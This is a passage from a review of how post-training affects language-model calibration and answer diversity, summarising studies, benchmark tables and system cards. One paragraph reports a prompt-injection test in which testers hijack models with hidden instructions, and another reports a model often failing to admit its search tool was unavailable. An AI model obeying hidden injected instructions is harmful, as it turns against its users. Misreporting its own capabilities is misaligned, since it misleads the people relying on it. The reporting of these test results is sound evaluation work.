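Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested whether a temperature fitted on one kind of task works on another. They fitted it either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, the set of general instructions and answers. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions.

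| Post-trained model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions improved the calibration of all four models. A temperature fitted on general instructions worked about as well for OLMo 2, hardly helped Mistral, and made the calibration of the other two worse. This was a hard test, because predicting the words of a long answer is very different from choosing a letter. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 2022 finding that one temperature worked for three sets of questions, but it shows that a developer can't assume a temperature fitted on one kind of task will work on another.

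In other cases, the ranking itself gets worse. Cox and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. AUC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat version on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions. Rescaling these uncertainty scores would not close the gap, because it leaves their order unchanged.

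When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model's AUC rose to 0.836 and 0.731 on the two sets, closing about half the gap with the base model, whose AUC hardly changed. The chat model had evidently become more sensitive to wording, so a test that uses only one wording of each question may understate how much information the model has about its own reliability.

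### A different temperature for every token

A single temperature applies the same adjustment to a connecting word as to a disputed fact. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses a small extra network to set a temperature for each token from the language model's internal state. Training rewards high confidence where the model's top token matches an example answer and pushes the probabilities toward equality where it doesn't. The method keeps the order of the candidates for any one token, but it can improve the ranking of answers across questions, because a doubtful answer's confidence can drop below that of a more reliable answer to another question.

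For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a single temperature reduced ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270, while the adaptive method reduced it to 0.125. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.221 with no correction, 0.187 with a single temperature and 0.069 with the adaptive method. Xie and colleagues trained the extra network on general instructions, not on these benchmarks, so the correction carried over to new tasks.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. The model got 47.4% of the MMLU questions right, so stating 47.4% confidence every time would score 0.249 (0.474 × 0.526). The uncorrected model did worse than that, at 0.313, and the adaptive method did slightly better, at 0.227. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 32.2%, stating that confidence every time would score 0.218. The adaptive method reduced ECE there from 0.507 to 0.197, but its Brier score was still worse, at 0.264. A developer who looked only at the drop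 in ECE would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

### Using the base model as a reference

A developer who has the base model can recalibrate the post-trained model without knowing the right answers. The method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models give the highest probability to the same answer.

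The fit leaves out questions where the two models give different options the highest probability, because enough of them would push the temperature far too high. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 60% while the post-trained model gives B 95%. Temperature doesn't change which option is ahead, so no temperature can bring B below 50%. The closest match to the base model is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 50%.

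But leaving out the questions on which the two models disagree discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, found that base and post-trained models typically disagreed on 29% of the questions in a medical exam set and 47% of those in a math set. Post-training has also changed the model's answer on these questions, so a correction that ignores them may not suit them. Adding about half of them back improved calibration, but adding all of them at full weight helped less. They therefore weighted each question by how close the base model came to choosing the post-trained model's answer. If the base model gives its top answer 40% and the post-trained model's answer 32%, the ratio is 0.8. They multiplied this by the average of the same ratio in other base models, so an average of 0.5 would give a weight of 0.4. Across 12 models, this reduced the average ECE on the medical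 questions from 0.067 with the earlier method to 0.051.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two kinds of question differ inside the models. When both models chose the same answer, their predictions were similar through all the layers, and post-training had mainly inflated the final confidence. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer. By taking this difference into account, the researchers reduced the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.029. Fitting a temperature with the right answers reduced it to 0.015.

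These methods use probabilities over a fixed set of options. For free-form answers, Tan and colleagues measure confidence as the average probability the base model assigns to the tokens in the post-trained model's answer. For the Llama model in the earlier table, this reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions, where fitting a temperature with the right answers reduced it to 0.046. The base model's probabilities are evidently unreliable on some questions. A developer with an answer key should use it in the release test and use base-model methods only for tasks without one. Most customers can't use these methods unless the developer gives them access to the base model.

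### Setting a limit for release

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls for a calibration score next to every main benchmark score but does not set a threshold for acceptable calibration. No single threshold would suit every use. A threshold is easiest to justify when someone will act on the model's confidence and the harm from a mistake is known.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $50 and having a person check an answer costs $5. A check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 10%, so the company should check every answer in which the model has less than 90% confidence. In the earlier example, where RLHF raised an answer's probability from 80% to 97%, the company would skip the check and lose an average of $10, twice what the check costs. A suitable rule would require answers just above 90% confidence to be right at least 90% of the time, after allowing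 for sampling error. A model that gets 93 of 100 such answers right hasn't passed, because its true accuracy could plausibly be 88%. If it gets 930 of 1,000 right, it passes, because its true accuracy is plausibly no lower than 91%.

The harm an error does depends on what a general chatbot is used for, so the developer could compare the chatbot with its base model instead. One possible rule is that ECE may rise by no more than 0.02 on any set of questions, and AUC may not fall by more than sampling error can explain. The 0.02 limit is a judgment, but GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074, which would have exceeded even a limit of 0.05. A ratio limit, such as double the base model's ECE, would be a poor choice because it would fail a model whose ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.015, which matters little in practice.

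Comparison with the base model has its own weakness, since a base model can be badly calibrated too. It also gives no standard for verbalized confidence, because a base model may not state its confidence sensibly. For verbalized confidence, the developer needs a fixed limit, such as requiring that at least 85% of the claims the model calls 90% certain be right. Poetry needs no calibration limit, but medicine and law need separate tests and stricter limits, because good results on trivia could hide bad results in those fields.

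### What to do when a model fails

If the test shows that only the scale has changed, the developer can publish a temperature for each kind of task it tested. Customers can apply that temperature only to the probabilities they use as confidence, leaving the sampling temperature and therefore the answers unchanged.

If the ranking has worsened, the developer can provide a separate confidence score. Tan and colleagues trained a small component that estimates the base model's internal state from the post-trained model's, then calculates confidence from that estimate. The post-trained model still writes the answer. On TriviaQA, this reduced the Llama model's ECE to 0.039, nearly as low as the ECE from running the full base model, with very little extra computation.

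A model can also be trained to state its own confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to do this both before and after it reasons, with a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and a target. Squared error, like log-loss, is a proper scoring rule.

Retraining can also repair the token probabilities, but it can make calibration worse or reduce accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave a small Qwen3 model well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made calibration worse. The DPO comparison is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, because the rejected answers to the math and trivia questions were blank. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on general instructions while encouraging less concentrated predictions. This reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.335 to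 0.082, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The Llama model lost only about 2 points of accuracy on those questions but almost 6 points on average across five other benchmarks. A developer who retrains a model to fix its calibration therefore has to run all the other release tests again.

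## Do released models still show these effects, and do developers now test for them?

Released models still tend to repeat themselves when they answer the same open-ended question many times. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, this repetition increased between 2024 and 2026. Some recent models give fairly accurate confidence estimates, but others are badly overconfident. Developers publish long lists of release tests, but a 2026 review of nine model reports found no calibration results.

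### How often one model repeats itself

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 post-trained models at a temperature of 1 and counted how many were meaningfully different. The leading commercial models averaged fewer than three distinct answers per prompt. The table shows eight of the 20 models and includes a second score, out of 10, that combines variety and quality.

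| Model | Different answers out of ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

For comparison with the lowest figure, a model that gave one answer 87% of the time and a second answer the other 13% would average about 1.75 different answers in ten responses.

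Larger models often gave less varied answers. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 3.25 for the 9-billion model and 3.03 for the 27-billion model. GPT-4o was an exception, giving slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Some of the small models' variety came from poor answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers, but its combined score was lower than those of the larger Llama 3.1 models. Gemma 2 2B had the highest combined score of all 20, which means that much of its variety was useful. The comparison shows that these products were repetitive, but it includes no base models, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

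Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar repetition across more than 70 models. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with GPT-4, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and compared the answers using embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8.

They call their sampling settings "maximally aggressive", but one of them, a top-p of 0.9, made the answers less varied by discarding the least likely tokens, roughly the last 10% of the probability at each step. They also tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, at a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

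Different models also gave similar answers to the same prompt, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases when writing an advertisement for iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

### How similar should two answers be?

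Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, so their embeddings will be similar even if they contain different ideas. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers as 0.1 to 0.2, but they note that this only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline.

As a stricter baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of paired answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Much of the similarity measured in that study, but not all of it, therefore came from answering the same question.

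Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a "hivemind", but do not claim to have ruled one out.

They also reexamined the original study's main example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and found that the models had one favorite comparison, a river, and many rare alternatives. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers had appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had another language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. In answers that the original researchers shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

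This corrects the description, but the answers are still very repetitive. Among the 617 new answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. But "time" was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the models are usually less repetitive than this.

The rare alternatives matter because a user may be able to get them with a different prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the diversity they measured. Prompting may work less well on a heavily trained model. When Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value question, they gradually got worse at taking the other side, even when told to.

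### Are different models becoming more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 prompts that Jiang and colleagues used, plus ten items from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe.

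The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different providers within each period. They measured embedding distance and fitted a straight line to its average over time:

average distance = α + β × period number

The slope, β, was −0.01385 per period for the Alternate Uses Task and −0.00167 for the other prompts. From the first period to the ninth, the fitted distance fell by about 0.11 on the Alternate Uses Task, or about 22% from a start of roughly 0.50. On the other prompts it fell by about 0.013, or about 4% from roughly 0.34. The slope was negative on both sets in all 1,000 random selections of which model represented each provider.

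The study used one answer per prompt from each model, so it can't show whether any model had become more repetitive. Two models that each always produce the same story have no variety, but the distance between them is large if their stories are different.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar answers were within and between models. They tested 15 open-weight models, with one release a year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). They collected at least 30 usable answers to 279 prompts from each model and compared the answers on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style.

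In newer models, answers from the same model became significantly more alike on 17 measures and less alike on five. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 measures and more alike on seven.

Qiu and colleagues' results partly conflict with the trend that Patel and colleagues reported. Like Patel and colleagues, they found that the distance between models fell when measured with whole-answer embeddings, in their case by 10%. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%.

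The sentence-level measure may capture similarity of content better than the embeddings do. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, and the ratings correlated at 0.606 with the sentence-level measure and 0.417 with the embeddings. The embeddings were hardly related to people's ratings of similarity in form. A fall in embedding distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users see increasingly similar answers from different models.

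The choice of baseline also affects how alike today's models seem. In a test of 18 current models, the average embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, 0.176 between answers from different models to the same prompt, and 0.895 between answers picked at random across all prompts. Compared with the random pairs, answers from different models look almost as similar as repeated answers from one model. But they are 74% farther apart than repeated answers are, so asking a second model will usually produce a more different answer than asking the first one again.

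The cause of the changes over time is unclear because the models' sizes and designs changed along with their training, and Qiu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that allowed it. To study training more directly, they compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families with published training stages. The embedding distance between the two families' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which indicates that the answers became more similar in content. Their opening and closing phrases became less alike over the same stages.

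### A user's test of random names

Individual users still find repetition with simple experiments, much as janus did in 2022. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* (early 2026), Smith described asking five Claude models for a random male or female name, 37,500 times in all. When asked for a male name with the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. If its true probability of answering "Marcus" were below 97%, 100 in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

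Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 214 distinct names in 7,500 trials, but because it used a few of them very often, the effective number was about 22. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the effective number was about 79. Smith could not tell whether a change in training, sampling or something else caused the improvement.

These totals combine requests for male and female names and many versions of the prompt, including some with random words or characters added. The models' answers to any single version were therefore usually less varied than their combined answers.

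Changing the prompt sometimes made the names less varied. In one version, Smith told the models to imagine all the names from every culture and period as a "flat, uniform distribution". This more than doubled the number of distinct names overall, but when Smith asked Sonnet 4.5 for a female name this way, with nothing else added, all 105 answers were "Amara". Adding four random English words to the request worked better, perhaps because each set of words suggested different names.

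### Is the confidence that models state reliable?

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures accuracy and calibration on the same questions. The table gives the results for seven of the models tested. The last column is calculated from each model's accuracy and shows the Brier score the model would have received if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for constant confidence |
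|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models did better than constant confidence, so their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also improved between some releases. ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.069 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 0.198 to 0.086 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro Preview. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the newer generation, had the highest ECE in the table. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

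Other tests show more overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models answer questions as agents and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers 90 or higher. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. A company that sent only answers rated below 90 to human review would check almost none of the model's answers and miss most of its errors.

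Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. For ratings of 90 to 100, it was close to calibrated in the standard test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The second result comes from at most 118 answers, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

High confidence was a better guide to accuracy in a test that had models fill gaps in proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an overall expected calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that none of the models it tested is well calibrated. But at the highest confidence level, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.2's highest confidence ratings were therefore reliable in this test, although its lower ratings were less so.

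A model's confidence can also be much too high overall and still help predict which problems it will solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then give a probability of success for each. The probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it solved than for those it didn't.

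Selecting only problems the model rated above 50% may have added to the overconfidence. If a model overestimates its chances on some problems and underestimates them on others, this selection favors the overestimates. The study also can't show how accurate the model's estimates were for problems it rated below 50%.

None of these tests compares a model before and after post-training, as OpenAI's plot did for GPT-4. They show whether people can rely on a product's confidence, but not whether post-training made that confidence more or less reliable.

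### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that ran Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

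A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, not its calibration. If a model sounds certain every time and is wrong 4.2% of the time, its users still can't tell which answers are wrong. It is less overconfident than if it were wrong 12.2% of the time, but only because it makes fewer mistakes.

A model can also make fewer errors by abstaining, or declining to answer. If a model that gets 12 of 100 questions wrong instead declined a random half of the questions, it would make about six errors, but its remaining answers would be no more reliable and its confidence in them no more accurate. Abstention helps most when the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

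OpenAI also tested whether Astra would admit that it couldn't search the web when its search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra. The test measures honesty about one known limitation, not calibration.

The system card reports security tests that use repeated attempts. In one, outside testers tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in other content. Given 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test shows whether any of the attempts succeeds, but it doesn't measure how much the model's acceptable answers vary.

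*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports for nine models or model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reports for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The paper presents the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow. According to the paper, the review is illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. Developers may also run calibration tests without publishing the results.

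No developer appears to have publicly explained why it leaves diversity out of its release tests. Dierking and colleagues, who work at universities, describe narrowing as an intended effect of post-training, because developers want good behavior to be reliable and bad behavior to be rare. They add that the same pressure can suppress legitimate alternatives. This may partly explain why a developer would not treat every loss of variety as a fault, but it does not justify failing to measure the loss.

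### The case for reporting calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, published in September 2026, argues that calibration should be a standard result for every model instead of a specialist topic. If two models are both right 90% of the time but only one gives its wrong answers lower confidence, that one is more useful. The paper also argues that developers train for what they measure, so calibration will keep getting worse as long as they measure only accuracy.

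It gives three examples of how poor calibration can spread. Researchers often use one language model to grade another, and an overconfident grader can distort the rankings. They also train models on text written by other models, and this can pass on confident mistakes. And when several AI agents work in sequence, each one builds on the overconfident errors of the one before it.

Current scoring makes the problem worse, according to research the paper cites. Most benchmarks give zero points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

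Reporting calibration can take little extra work, because many benchmarks already record whether each answer is right and a tester only has to add a confidence score. The paper recommends that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers treat missing calibration results as a flaw in a study's methods.

This is convincing for multiple-choice questions, math and code, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to the open-ended requests that many people make of chatbots. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to define a correct answer, or the model's confidence in it, when many answers are acceptable. Results on stated confidence would also be comparable only if developers used the same prompts. The paper argues from existing research and has no new experiments showing that reporting calibration would improve it.

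### What outsiders can still check

The public can no longer repeat the 2022 experiments on the original models. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 from its public API in March 2023 but kept it available to approved researchers. It shut down text-davinci-002 and davinci in January 2024.

The post-trained GPT-4 remained available for longer. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists the June 2023 version among the models studied through OpenAI's standard API. But OpenAI never offered GPT-4's base model through its public API, so outsiders could reproduce at most the post-trained half of the calibration plot.

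Token probabilities are also harder to get than in 2022. OpenAI added them to its chat API in December 2023 but did not offer them for its first reasoning model, o1, when it released o1 in 2024. Janus could read the probability of each random number directly, while Smith had to estimate the probabilities of names from thousands of requests.

Repeated sampling costs money, which limits what outsiders can test. Qiu and colleagues needed at least 30 usable answers to every prompt, so they chose smaller commercial models to keep costs down. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

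A model's name also may not identify a fixed version. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that an API name refers to a live service, and the developer can change the model behind it. OpenAI's version names included a date up to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6's had a code name instead. Testers therefore need to record when they collected the answers, because a later test under the same name may not test the same model.

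Open-weight models solve most of these problems. Anyone can keep a copy, read all the token probabilities and rerun a test years later. With Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, outsiders can also compare the base model with every stage of post-training, which they could not do for text-davinci-002 or GPT-4. Researchers can use these models to study how training changes diversity and calibration, but not to find out what happened inside a commercial model trained on different data. For that, they still need the developer to publish the comparison or give them access to the base model.
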